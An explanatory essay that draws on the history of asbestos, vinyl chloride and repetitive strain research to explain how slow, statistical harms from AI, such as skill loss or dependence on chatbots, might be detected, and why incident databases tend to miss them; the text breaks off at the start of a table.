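# What occupational epidemiology teaches about detecting slow, statistical harms from AI

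## Why do some harms never appear as incidents?

Occupational epidemiology is the study of illness and injury among workers and their work-related causes. Because examining one patient rarely settles what caused an illness, epidemiologists compare how often a disease occurs in people who do a particular job or handle a particular substance with how often it occurs in similar people who do not. This is how they traced harm to asbestos, repetitive movements and night work, usually long after the damage had begun. Artificial intelligence (AI) may pose the same kind of problem. If people who rely on it slowly lose a skill, there will be no single incident to report, and the loss will show only as somewhat worse average performance than among people who do not rely on it.

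A scaffold collapse, by contrast, happens at a known minute, the employer can name the injured, and an inspector can examine the bolts. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, recorded 124 deaths of workers in incidents at work in the year to March 2025, including 35 from falls and 17 of people trapped by something that collapsed or overturned (HSE, 2025). It recorded 126 the following year, and the same report gives 2,146 deaths in 2024 from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by past exposure to asbestos (HSE, 2026). HSE's *Health and safety at work* (2025) puts all lung disease deaths from past exposures at work at about 11,000 a year. That is nearly ninety times the accident figure, although the comparison is a little unfair to present-day employers, since many of these deaths reflect working conditions decades ago. HSE derives the 11,000 partly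 from death certificates and partly from epidemiological estimates, rather than counting each death individually, because a lung cancer from asbestos looks like one from cigarettes.

Slow statistical harm is damage that appears as a raised rate in a group, often after a delay, and that nobody can prove in any single case.

### Four thousand extra cases

Detecting such harm requires a measure of exposure, which is contact with the suspected cause, described by its kind, amount, duration and timing. It also requires a denominator, the number of people, hours or decisions exposed, because a count of cases alone doesn't give a rate. Fifty cases of an illness is a much higher rate among a thousand people than among a million. Epidemiologists can then divide the rate in exposed people by the rate in comparable unexposed people to get the rate ratio. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio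 of 2 means the outcome is twice as common among the exposed.

If an illness strikes 2% of unexposed people each year, 20,000 cases would be expected among one million comparable exposed people even without the exposure. If the rate ratio (RR) is 1.2, 24,000 of them fall ill, and the exposure accounts for the 4,000 extra cases. The attributable fraction, (RR − 1)/RR, is the share of cases among exposed people that would not have occurred without the exposure. Here it is 0.2/1.2, or one in six.

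Nothing distinguishes the 4,000 from the other 20,000. Each of the 24,000 patients can truthfully hear from a doctor that the illness would probably have come anyway, since the odds are five to one in favour of that. If all of them sued, and the courts asked each whether the exposure was more likely than not to blame, every one would lose. (The arithmetic even leans towards the exposure. If it also hastened, by a few months, some illnesses that were due within the same year, it played a part in more than one case in six, and the rate ratio alone cannot reveal how many.)

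The picture changes as the ratio grows:

| Rate ratio | Extra cases per million exposed people | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4,000 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 10,000 | 33% |
| 2 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 4 | 60,000 | 75% |

The row for a ratio of 2 has legal weight in Britain. In 1907 a government committee held that the state could not compensate workers for diseases that are also common outside work, because "no-one can tell" which cases the work had caused. The Industrial Injuries Advisory Council advises ministers on benefits for people whom work has made ill. Its *Diseases with multiple known causes and rebuttal* (2015) explains that the council now answers this objection by looking for circumstances in which a job at least doubles the risk. In the paper's example, 20 in every 1,000 asbestos workers get lung cancer, compared with 5 in every 1,000 other people, so asbestos accounts for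 15 of every 20 cases among the workers. Each of these cancers is therefore 75% likely to be due to asbestos, and all 20 workers have a claim, including the five who would have got cancer anyway. At a ratio of 1.2, the same reasoning leaves all 24,000 without a claim.

The council also corrects the mistake of treating causes as mutually exclusive. Its example splits the asbestos workers into smokers and non-smokers. Among every 1,000 smokers who also worked with asbestos, 36 develop lung cancer. One would have developed it without either exposure. Asbestos alone accounts for three cases, smoking alone for eight, and the two acting together for 24. Avoiding smoking would have prevented 89% of the cases and avoiding asbestos 75%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because either step would have prevented the 24 cases that needed both exposures. A strong, familiar cause therefore does not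 rule out a weaker, new one. If a lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot all evening becomes depressed, the loneliness does not prove that the chatbot played no part.

A harm that individuals cannot see may be obvious in aggregate data. A doctor with 1,000 of the exposed people as patients would expect 20 cases a year and see about 24. Such a count varies by four or five from year to year by chance, so the doctor would notice nothing. Across the whole million, chance moves the count by only about 140, so an excess of 4,000 is unmistakable, provided that someone knows who was exposed and what their rate would otherwise have been. Both conditions are hard to meet. If nobody recorded the exposure, and the million were part of a population of 50 million with the same 2% baseline risk, national statistics would show 1,004,000 cases instead of 1,000,000. A small change in doctors' diagnostic habits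 could produce that 0.4% rise by itself.

This is why epidemiologists rely on surveillance, the ongoing collection and analysis of health or outcome data to guide action. A hospital that codes every diagnosis the same way for thirty years provides much of what surveillance needs, whether or not anyone there has a particular hazard in mind.

### When a few cases are enough

Some diseases are so rare that a few cases stand out without elaborate statistics. *Angiosarcoma of the Liver Among Polyvinyl Chloride Workers* (1974), a report from the US Centers for Disease Control, described four men with a liver cancer that struck only about 25 people a year in the United States. All four worked in one section of a B.F. Goodrich plastics plant in Kentucky, which employed about 270 people. At the national rate, in a population of some 210 million, a group of that size would have about one case every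 30,000 years. The section had four cases in just over six years. Middle-aged men probably ran a higher risk than the average American, and more than 270 people must have passed through the section over time, but no plausible correction for these factors would explain the difference.

Two company doctors spotted the pattern by asking patients about their work. Within the year the US workplace safety regulator proposed to cut the permitted concentration of vinyl chloride, the gas from which the plant made its plastic, from 500 parts per million to 1. Yet the pattern could have been missed, because doctors had diagnosed cirrhosis in two of the four men and only autopsies revealed the cancer. The men had worked with the material for between 14 and 27 years before they fell ill, which gives an idea of the latency, the time between first exposure and detectable outcome. ChatGPT, which brought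 generative AI to a mass public, is four years old. Harms from chatbots may well have much shorter latencies than cancers do, but if any take 14 years, they cannot show up in data yet.

Some AI harms resemble the Kentucky cancers. Lawyers hardly ever submitted invented court rulings before chatbots could write them, so a handful of cases was enough to identify the cause. Fake videos of company directors ordering bank transfers also have almost no background rate. But much of the worry about AI concerns outcomes that were already common. Workers who hand a task to AI may lose the ability to do it unaided, but people lose skills for many other reasons too. Users of companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, may come to depend on them. Pupils may learn less when AI does half of their work. An algorithm that allocates medical care or credit may give one group slightly less than its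 due in thousands of decisions. Firms may hire fewer beginners because of AI, but a rejected applicant cannot tell whether the cause was AI or a bad year. Some of these harms may turn out to be small or absent.

AI harms also differ in who is exposed. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) separates personal AI exposure, a person's own use of AI, from ambient AI exposure, which comes through institutions, platforms and other people. For example, an algorithm may decide the insurance claim of someone who has never used a chatbot. People harmed by ambient exposure may not even know that they were exposed.

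### What an incident database can hold

The main public record of AI harm is a set of incident databases, which collect reported AI failures or harms. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers supply and editors check, and 9,218 in the monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The AI Incident Database defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. A third database, AIAAIC, requires a "sudden" event. The OECD's definition is looser and includes a "circumstance or series of events", but its monitor works from clusters of news articles, so a slow harm appears there only after journalists report it.

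*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, treats one harmful event or one continuous episode as one incident, and it instructs the language model that sorts the reports to keep round-up and trend pieces separate. This makes sense for crashes and frauds, because it avoids counting one accident five times when five newspapers cover it. But a trend piece is about the only kind of news story in which a raised rate of harm could appear.

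Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter a database. The harm must be detectable, somebody must recognise AI as the cause, a record must survive, the record must reach a person willing to report it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope. If a case had an even chance of passing each filter, one in 64 would reach the database. The 4,000 extra patients are far less likely to appear there, because nobody can recognise any of them as a case of AI harm. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model, in a country where English is not the main language, that penalises people in certain postcodes until the lender replaces it. No claimant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and nobody ever names the pattern. News sources favour cases that are acute, dramatic, plainly due to AI and reported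 in English.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC for *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They note that both sources define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over months or years are unlikely to appear in them, while sensational and familiar topics such as deepfake impersonation may be over-reported. They declined to guess at long-run effects when coding. This limitation matters for their main result, that most reported incidents hurt people who had not used the AI system. They point out that weaker critical thinking, psychological addiction and isolation may fall largely on users. If those harms are common, the true balance of harm between users and bystanders could be quite different from the one in the databases.

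Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, had the same problem with 1,331 incidents involving children, most of them from the OECD monitor. They coded 316 as sexualisation, typically fake nude images, and 79 as addiction or compulsive use. They say explicitly that these counts do not rank the dangers to children, because dependence and subtle persuasion "rarely produce a discrete reportable event", and a harm's frequency in their collection is not its frequency among children. One of their cases is a fourteen-year-old who talked to a persona on the Character.AI platform for several months and then died by suicide. Such a relationship can last for months without any single message breaking a safety rule, and this one entered the record because the child died.

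*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that the database's editors do index some harms spread over thousands of people, even where no individual shows any damage, but that these are perhaps the hardest entries to analyse or compare. An example is the allegation that YouTube recommended election-fraud videos disproportionately to viewers who already doubted the result. Harms can also be hard to date and count. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and the editors could not establish when the algorithm began to do harm or when the harm to the families ended. It is also unclear whether the scandal is one incident or one per family. Unlike the 4,000, though, the Dutch families could at least be identified.

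One proposed remedy is to combine small incidents. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that existing AI frameworks assess incidents one at a time, whereas EU rules require banks and other financial firms to combine computer failures that share a root cause. Combining incidents would help with large numbers of fake sexual images, where each image is a recognisable wrong. It would do less for slow statistical harm, because someone must first recognise that the cases belong together.

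The same paper cites roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users a week who show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. That is about 0.06% of the 850 million or so weekly users that Mengesha and colleagues give for December 2025. Whether that rate is high depends on what share of comparable people who do not use ChatGPT would show the same signs in a week. A company's logs don't contain that figure. Parikh and colleagues liken research on such logs to studying the effects of smoking with data from cigarette buyers alone.

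Incident counts are also hard to compare over time. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a rising count combines changes in people's readiness to report, the use of AI, and the frequency of harm per use. They try to separate the three with outside estimates of exposure, but the databases don't record how much AI is used. If reports double in a year when use triples and newspapers lose interest, the count alone can't show whether the systems have become more or less dangerous.

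## How was asbestos disease found, and why did it take so long?

Asbestos is the trade name for a group of fibrous minerals that do not burn. Manufacturers wove them into cloth, mixed them into cement and packed them around boilers and pipes. People who breathe the dust may develop asbestosis (scarring that gradually stiffens the lungs), lung cancer, or mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen).

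The first evidence against asbestos had the same weakness as an incident database. Each report described one patient, and nobody knew how many other people had breathed the dust. Garfinkel's 1984 history of the American research dates the first English report of lung scarring in an asbestos worker to 1906. The Home Office, then the ministry in charge of factory inspection, examined 40 asbestos workers in 1910 and 1911. According to Regan's *A Study of Pulmonary Function in Asbestosis* (1971), it saw no evidence of a serious hazard. Forty people were too few to rule one out, because even if one asbestos worker in twenty had been ill, a sample of that size would have included no sick workers about one time in eight.

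In 1924 the English pathologist W. E. Cooke described a woman of 33 who had started working with asbestos 20 years earlier. Her lungs were badly scarred, and the scars contained asbestos fibres, which was direct evidence linking the dust to the damage. But she also had chronic tuberculosis, which scars lungs too, and nobody could tell from her case alone how much of the scarring each had caused.

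Some insurers acted before doctors had reached a conclusion. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* (Lemen and Landrigan, 2017) reports that American and Canadian companies began refusing to cover asbestos workers around 1918 because of the cost. An insurer knows both how many policies it has sold and how many claims it has paid, so it can calculate a claim rate.

Britain's factory inspectorate produced the country's first proper measurement of what share of asbestos workers were sick. In 1930 Edward Merewether, a doctor, and Charles Price, an engineer, reported on 363 workers in the asbestos textile industry. About a quarter had scarred lungs. The proportion rose with length of service, from none of those with under five years to about four in five of those with twenty years or more. Tuberculosis alone could hardly have produced that pattern, and the government introduced dust regulations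 the following year. But Merewether and Price examined only people still at work, so they missed those who had already left through illness. Surveying living workers is also a poor way to find a cancer that usually kills soon after it appears.

### Post-mortem evidence

Pathologists found the cancers. In 1935 two Americans, Lynch and Smith, described lung cancer in a man with severe asbestosis. Richard Doll, the British epidemiologist best known for linking smoking with lung cancer, later reviewed such discoveries in *Pott and the prospects for prevention* (1975). He recalled that the 1935 report attracted little attention, even though lung cancer was still uncommon in the United States.

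In 1949, after earlier reports of single cases, Merewether published post-mortem findings on 235 people with asbestosis, of whom 31 (13.2%) had lung cancer. Among 6,884 people with silicosis, a similar lung scarring caused by quartz dust, 91 (1.3%) had lung cancer. Silicosis was a good comparison because both groups had breathed dust at work and had scarred lungs, so neither of those facts alone could explain the tenfold difference.

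Merewether's evidence was weaker than it looked. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* (Klebe, Leigh and colleagues, 2019) compares his figures with those of the pathologist Gloyne, who found lung cancer in 14.1% of his asbestosis cases and 6.9% of his silicosis cases. Gloyne's rate for asbestosis was close to Merewether's, but his rate for silicosis was about five times higher. Lung cancer was therefore only about twice as common in asbestosis as in silicosis in Gloyne's data, compared with ten times as common in Merewether's.

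The percentage in such a series depends on which bodies are examined. Doll pointed out that a widow might receive compensation if her husband had died of a dust disease, which made a post-mortem more likely for miners with chest symptoms than for other men. *Asbestos Exposure and Neoplasia* (Selikoff, Churg and Hammond, 1964) lists sceptics' other objections: complicated cases were more likely to be autopsied, many reports omitted smoking habits, and a collection of deaths reveals little about the whole workforce. A series can show that cancer is common among people who died with asbestosis, but not how many asbestos workers get cancer.

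Germany nevertheless found this kind of evidence sufficient. Three German papers linked asbestosis and lung cancer in 1938, and according to Klebe and colleagues, the government made the combination a compensable disease in 1943. That was twelve years before the study that most English-speaking scientists treat as the proof.

### Observed and expected deaths

Doll supplied that proof in 1955 with a study of a textile factory in Rochdale owned by Turner & Newall, the largest asbestos company in Britain. He followed 113 men who had worked for at least 20 years where they were liable to breathe asbestos, rather than starting with the sick or the dead. Thirty-nine had died, 11 of them from lung cancer.

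To judge whether that is too many, an epidemiologist needs to know how many deaths to expect. The standardised mortality ratio (SMR) divides the deaths observed in a group by the deaths expected from general population rates for the same ages and years. The calculation for lung cancer in Doll's group follows.

1. Add up the years during which each man was alive and under observation, and sort them by his age and the calendar period.
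2. Multiply the years in each age and period by the national lung cancer death rate for men of that age in that period.
3. Add the products. The total was 0.8 expected deaths.
4. Divide the observed deaths by the expected: 11 / 0.8 = 13.75.

Many authors multiply the ratio by 100, so that 100 means "normal" and the figure for Doll's men is 1,375. For deaths from all causes, the ratio was 39 / 15.4, or about 2.5. Lung cancer accounted for about ten of the 23.6 excess deaths, and lung and heart disease accompanied by asbestosis accounted for the rest.

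Doll described the lung cancer risk as of the order of ten times normal, a prudent estimate given so few deaths. There were 11 deaths where 0.8 were expected, a ratio of 13.75, and allowing for chance, the true ratio could be anywhere between about 7 and 25. If the risk had been normal, 11 or more deaths would occur only about once in a billion trials. The attributable fraction is 12.75 / 13.75, or 93%, far above the 50% that corresponds to the doubling of risk now used in British compensation policy.

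All 11 men with lung cancer also had asbestosis, and the risk was lower in men who had spent less time in the old, dustier conditions. These findings were correct, but they encouraged the belief that the 1931 dust regulations had already dealt with the problem.

Doctors linked mesothelioma to asbestos by an older method, observing individual patients. C. A. Sleggs, a physician at Kimberley in South Africa, noticed that some of his patients with fluid around the lungs did not respond to tuberculosis drugs. By Doll's account, he also noticed that all of them had come to the hospital from one direction. Sleggs sent them to Johannesburg, where biopsies revealed 16 mesotheliomas. The pathologist J. C. Wagner remembered seeing asbestos in the lungs of his first case and suggested it was the cause. At first this seemed absurd, because the patients included a housewife, a cattle herder, an insurance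 agent and an accountant. Detailed questioning established that all of them had lived near an open asbestos mine as children.

Wagner, Sleggs and a colleague published 33 cases of the tumour in 1960, all but one linked to the mining district. They could not calculate a rate because nobody knew how many people had grown up near the mines, but the tumour was so rare that this hardly mattered. A more serious problem was that an ordinary occupational study, relying on job records, would have classed most of these patients as unexposed. Parikh and colleagues, writing about AI, would call their exposure ambient.

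### The insulators

Irving Selikoff, a New York chest physician, wanted to know whether asbestos also endangered people who worked outside mines and factories. Insulation workers had lighter and more intermittent exposure, often to materials that were only 2% to 20% asbestos, and their union had kept exact membership records for decades. Selikoff, the pathologist Jacob Churg and the statistician Cuyler Hammond listed all 632 men on the rolls of two New York area branches at the end of 1942 and traced them to the end of 1962.

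The team counted each man's years of observation only from 20 years after his first exposure. Earlier work suggested that cancers rarely appeared sooner, so including the early years would have diluted the result. As in Rochdale, the team calculated expected deaths by multiplying the years of observation in each age group by the death rate for that age. Men aged 55 to 59 contributed 316 years between 1953 and 1957, and American white men of that age were dying of lung cancer at a rate of 10 per 10,000 a year, which gives 0.32 expected deaths. Across all ages, 2.0 lung cancer deaths were expected in that period, and 13 were observed.

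| Period | All deaths: observed / expected | Ratio | Lung and pleural cancer: observed / expected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1943–47 | 28 / 39.7 | 0.7 | 6 / 0.8 | 7.5 |
| 1948–52 | 54 / 50.8 | 1.1 | 8 / 1.4 | 5.7 |
| 1953–57 | 85 / 56.6 | 1.5 | 13 / 2.0 | 6.5 |
| 1958–62 | 88 / 54.4 | 1.6 | 18 / 2.4 | 7.5 |
| Whole study | 255 / 203.5 | 1.25 | 45 / 6.6 | 6.8 |

In the first five years the insulators died less often than other men, because men fit enough for a building trade are healthier than average (the healthy worker effect). A researcher looking only at total deaths up to 1947 might have concluded that insulation work improved health.

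Smoking was the obvious alternative explanation, and the team could not ask the men who had died whether they had smoked. They interviewed 320 of the 377 survivors and found that, in every age group, a larger share of the insulators than of other American men had smoked cigarettes. So they calculated the most that smoking could have raised the lung cancer rate. If every man in the country smoked at least a pack a day, the national rate would be about 3.4 times what it was. The insulators' rate was 6.8 times the national one, about twice what smoking could explain even under this unrealistic assumption. The calculation did not require smoking histories for the dead, and the same method works for any rival cause whose maximum effect is known.

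Four of the 255 deaths were from mesothelioma, and this time there was a defined group of workers to divide them by.

### Studies that wrongly reassured

Other researchers had meanwhile examined asbestos workers and found little wrong. The US Public Health Service published the most influential of these surveys in 1938. Its researchers measured dust, compared the readings with medical findings, and proposed a limit of 5 million particles per cubic foot of air. Lemen and Landrigan point out that most of the workers had under five years' service and only 66, or 12%, had more than ten. Three workers had asbestosis despite working below the proposed limit. The researchers acknowledged these weaknesses and said the limit might serve "tentatively" until better data were available.

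Such a survey could not have detected the cancer risk, because it examined only living workers and covered too few of them. In the mid-1940s, about 4 in every 10,000 American white men in their early fifties died of lung cancer each year. If all 66 long-serving workers had been that old and asbestos had raised their risk tenfold, the chance of even one lung cancer death among them in any one year would still have been less than one in four.

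The qualification was soon lost. By 1942 several states had adopted the limit. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a private body whose recommendations many regulators followed, adopted it in 1946 and did not recommend a lower one until 1968.

A wartime survey gave a second false reassurance. Shipyards were rapidly insulating warships with asbestos, and Philip Drinker, a health adviser to the US Maritime Commission, wrote that "often we must condone practices that we would not accept in peacetime". The Navy and the Commission surveyed workers at four yards and found three cases of asbestosis among the pipe coverers, all in men who had probably worked above the 1938 limit. They concluded that pipe covering was safe below that limit. But the great majority of the workers had under five years' exposure, and in 1930 Merewether and Price had found no scarring in workers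 exposed for so short a time. The survey results would therefore have been much the same whether the work was safe or deadly. Length of exposure is also the first thing to check in any survey that finds AI users unharmed.

Annual medical checks also fail, Doll observed, because cancer seldom gives early warning signs and its victims tend to be off sick on the day of the examination or to have changed jobs before the disease appears. He cited the British chromate industry, where the men and the management were convinced that there was no risk. A medical examination of all 724 employees found only one case of lung cancer, but six years of follow-up showed a lung cancer death rate more than three times the normal rate.

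The Rochdale factory was another example. Doll and the company updated the study in the mid-1960s and reported that the hazards to life had possibly disappeared, though they could not yet be confident. Only 198 men had reached 20 years' service by 1961, according to *The Rochdale Asbestos Cancer Studies and the Politics of Epidemiology* (Tweedale, 2007). Selikoff objected that 20 years was too short and that researchers should follow such men for at least 30. In the 1970s Doll and the statistician Julian Peto found excess lung cancer among workers first exposed after 1933, when the new dust rules applied.

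### Twenty years against forty

How long is long enough? Peto, Seidman and Selikoff (1982), in *Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers*, answered this for one disease with data on 17,800 North American insulators, followed from 1967 to 1979. Among men first employed between 1922 and 1946, the yearly death rate from mesothelioma fitted a simple formula:

death rate = b × t^k

Here t is the number of years since first exposure. The constant b depends on the kind and amount of asbestos, and k determines how steeply the risk rises. The best fit was k = 3.20 and b = 4.37 × 10⁻⁸.

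The formula gives about 0.64 deaths per 1,000 men a year 20 years after first exposure and about 5.8 after 40 years. Doubling the time multiplies the rate by 2^3.2, or roughly nine. Peto and colleagues doubted that the exponent was that precise and preferred to say that it lay between 3 and 4, which would make the increase between eightfold and sixteenfold. They also tried a formula in which the rate rises with the square of the time since a ten-year lag ended. It fitted the early years better and also makes the rate at 40 years nine times the rate at 20.

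For men in the wartime shipyards, the formula predicts seven to eight mesothelioma deaths per million a year five years after first exposure, or about one death every 130 years among a thousand men. Even this is too high, because the formula overstates the risk in the first 15 years. Forty years after first exposure, it predicts nearly six deaths a year among the same thousand men.

A worker's age at first exposure made little or no difference to the mesothelioma death rate a given number of years later, but those exposed younger had a much higher lifetime risk because they had more years left in which the rate could climb. Peto and colleagues estimated that about 15% of men first exposed at 20 would die of mesothelioma before 80, compared with 7% of those first exposed at 30 and under 1% of those first exposed at 50.

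The formula does not apply even to lung cancer, the other cancer that asbestos causes. Lung cancer risk rose sharply within about ten years of intense exposure in middle age, which may help explain why researchers established its link to asbestos first. Because latency varies by disease, no single waiting period covers every effect an exposure may have.

### Slow science and withheld evidence

Some of the delay was unavoidable. No method could have detected in 1920 the mesotheliomas that people working with asbestos that year would develop in the 1950s. Tuberculosis made early cases of asbestosis hard to recognize, and smoking, whose own effect on the lungs nobody had yet established, made it hard to link lung cancer to asbestos.

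Latency explains only part of the scientific delay. Selikoff's table shows six deaths from lung and pleural cancer among the insulators in 1943–47, against 0.8 expected. Chance alone would produce that many deaths about once in 5,000 trials, and the ratio of 7.5 was far more than smoking could explain. The union held the membership records at the time, and the death certificates existed. Anyone who had combined them in 1948 could have reported the danger to insulators 16 years before Selikoff did. The danger could go unnoticed without any concealment because nobody was responsible for making the comparison. Doll complained in 1975 that few industries kept suitable records until after someone had discovered a risk.

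Regulators acted quickly on asbestosis but were slow to deal with nearly everything else. Britain introduced rules in 1931, within a year of the factory survey, but they covered only the dustiest processes in asbestos factories, and Britain did not replace them until 1969. The 1931 rules did not cover laggers and carpenters, who cut and fitted the finished products. The new standard of 2 fibres per cubic centimetre of air was based on an estimate that 1% of workers would develop lung scarring after 50 years at that level. Nobody had estimated how well it protected against cancer, although Doll's paper had appeared 14 years earlier.

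American regulators had a similar warning from one of their own advisers. In 1956 Herbert Stokinger of the Public Health Service told the industrial hygienists' conference that its exposure limits were "nothing but educated guesses", and suggested an extra safety factor of 100 to 500 for substances that cause cancer. From 1962 Stokinger chaired the committee that set the limits, and Lemen and Landrigan say he then disregarded the evidence that asbestos causes cancer.

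The best evidence of the industry's role comes from Turner & Newall's archive, which litigation made public. Tweedale used it to show that the company tried to stop Doll's 1955 paper. Doll published anyway, so the attempt caused little delay. The company's control of data probably did more harm. Its medical officer Bill Kerns resigned in the mid-1960s, appalled by the dust and by the company's refusal to let him publish cases of mesothelioma. In 1971 another company doctor told Selikoff of several mesotheliomas at Rochdale that the published studies had left out. When Doll and Peto resumed work there, the company got them to agree not to publish without its approval.

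Peto broke that arrangement by presenting early results in America in 1976. Before he published in the *Lancet* two years later, managers pressed him to make changes. He accepted some but kept a passage on how white asbestos, the type the factory mainly used, reached the lining of the lung. He also kept his estimate of past dust levels, which the company considered too low. A higher estimate would have helped the company by making each fibre look less dangerous and the 2-fibre standard look safer. Peto called that standard, which was based on Rochdale data, "wildly wrong" in a private letter, and later regretted criticising it so indirectly in print.

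Tweedale is hostile to Doll's links with industry, and his suggestion that Doll softened drafts of the 1955 paper under pressure is an inference. The letters and the missing cases are harder to dispute.

Researchers disagree about when people knew enough to be at fault for not acting. Järvholm and Burdorf (2024), in *Asbestos and disease*, think the knowledge was available from the late 1960s and early 1970s, and that the failure was not acting on it in the 1970s. Lemen and Landrigan trace the neglect back to the 1930s. The earlier date is surely right for asbestosis. The evidence for cancer was strong by 1955 and overwhelming by 1964, after Selikoff had studied workers outside the factories. Yet American consumption of asbestos kept rising until 1973, and world consumption until 1980, when it reached about 4.7 million tons a year.

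### After the bans

Sweden and the United States banned the spraying of asbestos in 1973. Sweden, Norway and Iceland banned most uses in the early 1980s, and other countries followed over the next decades, with Canada waiting until the end of 2018. Some employers acted before their governments. Järvholm and Burdorf mention a Swedish shipyard whose managers gave up asbestos in the early 1970s after learning of the risk on a visit to the United States. The world still used about 1.3 million tons of asbestos in 2022.

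Mesothelioma deaths respond very slowly to changes in asbestos exposure. The Health and Safety Executive's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026) reports 2,146 deaths in 2024, down from 2,255 in 2023 and an average of 2,508 a year in 2011–20, when deaths had levelled off at about ten times the level of the early 1970s. Over 70% of those who die are now older than 75. Men born in 1935–39, who started work as asbestos use approached its peak, have had among the highest death rates at any given age. Deaths among men should keep falling through the 2020s, but a decline among women may not be clear until the end of the decade.

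These deaths also show how much harm the narrow 1931 rules allowed. The Executive cites an estimate that building work caused about 46% of the mesotheliomas in British men born in the 1940s, with carpentry alone causing 17%. Only about a third of women's cases in the 2000s were traced to their own job or to living with an exposed worker. Much of the rest probably came from asbestos in buildings and other everyday surroundings during the decades of heavy use.

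Death rates that reflect exposure in the 1960s can't show whether the safety measures of the 1990s worked. One way round this is to measure exposure directly. The Health and Safety Executive's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2025* (2025) cites research showing that the amount of asbestos in people's lungs fell steadily from those born in 1945 to those born in 1965, in step with their mesothelioma rates up to age 50. The amount kept falling among people born later, for whom there was no mesothelioma data yet.

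The other way is to compare generations at the same age. *Emerging evidence that the ban on asbestos use is reducing the occurrence* (Järvholm and Burdorf, 2015) did this in Sweden, comparing people born in 1955–79, most of whom started work after asbestos use had dropped in the mid-1970s, with people born in 1940–49. Among men, the younger group's rate of mesothelioma of the lung lining was 0.16 times the older group's (margin of error 0.11 to 0.25). Among women it was 0.47 times (0.23 to 0.97), a range that only just excludes no effect. At the older group's risk, the younger group would have had about 155 cases between 1988 and 2012, but it had 35, according to *Ban of asbestos has saved lives*, a summary of the study in Atlas of Science.

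*Occupation and mesothelioma in Sweden* (2016) examined mesothelioma incidence by occupation over the 27 years after Sweden's 1982 asbestos ban, and concluded that the ban had yet to show any clear effect in the group it followed. The most likely reason is that workers who had breathed asbestos long before the ban were still falling ill, which hid the benefit to younger people.

The generational comparison can't isolate the effect of the 1982 ban, because it reflects a series of measures, including earlier voluntary agreements between unions and employers. It also covers only people under 57, and most mesotheliomas appear decades later. But the 84% fall in mesothelioma among men is hard to attribute to anything except reduced asbestos exposure, because the disease has hardly any other common cause. Järvholm and Burdorf expect that a similar fall in lung cancer would be much harder to demonstrate,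 since changes in smoking and in exposure to radon, a radioactive gas, would also affect the figures.

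## What did repetitive strain show about harms that have no objective test?

A pathologist can find asbestos fibres in a lung, and a death certificate records a death, whether or not the worker ever complained, but aching arms leave no such evidence. People who repeat the same movements all day often report pain, numbness or weakness in the hands, arms or neck, and doctors who examine them frequently find nothing abnormal. These complaints are popularly called repetitive (or repetition) strain injury, RSI. Some people with the label have a recognised disorder such as carpal tunnel syndrome, in which pressure damages a nerve at the wrist. Others have a diffuse ache whose cause doctors still dispute. *Prevention of Occupational Overuse Syndrome in Keyboard Employment* (1996), from Australia's National Occupational Health and Safety Commission (NOHSC), covers both groups with one term, which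 it uses for a range of conditions marked by discomfort or persistent pain, with or without physical signs.

Aches of this kind are very common. For its *Epidemiological and ergonomic study of occupational factors*, the Institute of Occupational Medicine (IOM), a British research body, gave questionnaires to almost 4,500 keyboard users, and nearly 80% replied. Of these, 55% had experienced symptoms at some time and 49% in the last three months, but only 14% had consulted a doctor or other health professional. So roughly a quarter of those with symptoms had sought help. If half did, clinics would see twice as many patients even though no more people were in pain.

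Causes also overlap. Diabetes, rheumatoid arthritis and pregnancy can bring on carpal tunnel syndrome, and *Incidence and prevalence of upper-extremity musculoskeletal disorders* also names job stress, stress outside work and how people cope as causes of arm complaints in general. The number of cases found therefore depends heavily on the case definition, the rule for who counts as ill. Kozak, Schedlbauer and colleagues (2015), in *Association between work-related biomechanical risk factors and the occurrence of carpal tunnel syndrome*, report that estimates of the share of workers with the syndrome range from 0.6% to 61%, depending on the diagnostic criteria, the workers and the type of study.

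### Grading the jobs before examining the workers

In the 1980s Barbara Silverstein, Lawrence Fine and Thomas Armstrong of the University of Michigan found a way to test whether the work mattered without letting workers' complaints influence how they assessed it. Their 1986 paper, *Hand wrist cumulative trauma disorders in industry*, compared 574 workers at six sites and found more hand and wrist disorders in jobs that combined high force with high repetition. Their 1987 paper, *Occupational Factors and Carpal Tunnel Syndrome*, studied carpal tunnel syndrome alone, in 652 workers at seven plants.

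1. Investigators who knew nothing about the workers' health walked through the plants and sorted 39 jobs by force and repetition. A job was highly repetitive if its cycle took less than 30 seconds, or if the worker spent more than half of the cycle on one short sequence of movements. High force meant more than 4 kg of effort by the hand on average, and low force meant under 1 kg.
2. The team filmed at least three people in each job and recorded the electrical activity of their forearm muscles. This more careful look moved ten of the 39 jobs into a different category.
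3. They drew a random sample of 12 to 20 people from each job, all with at least a year in it.
4. Examiners who did not know how the team had graded the jobs interviewed and examined each worker.

To meet the case definition, a worker had to have pain, numbness or tingling in the part of the hand that the nerve serves. The symptoms had to be worse at night and to have begun in the current job. In the past year, they had to have occurred more than 20 times or lasted over a week. A sudden injury or rheumatoid arthritis ruled the worker out. The examiner also had to bring on the symptoms by holding the wrist bent for up to a minute or by tapping over the nerve. Twenty-five workers met the interview criteria, and 14 met the full definition.

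| Type of job | Workers | Cases | Share | Odds ratio |
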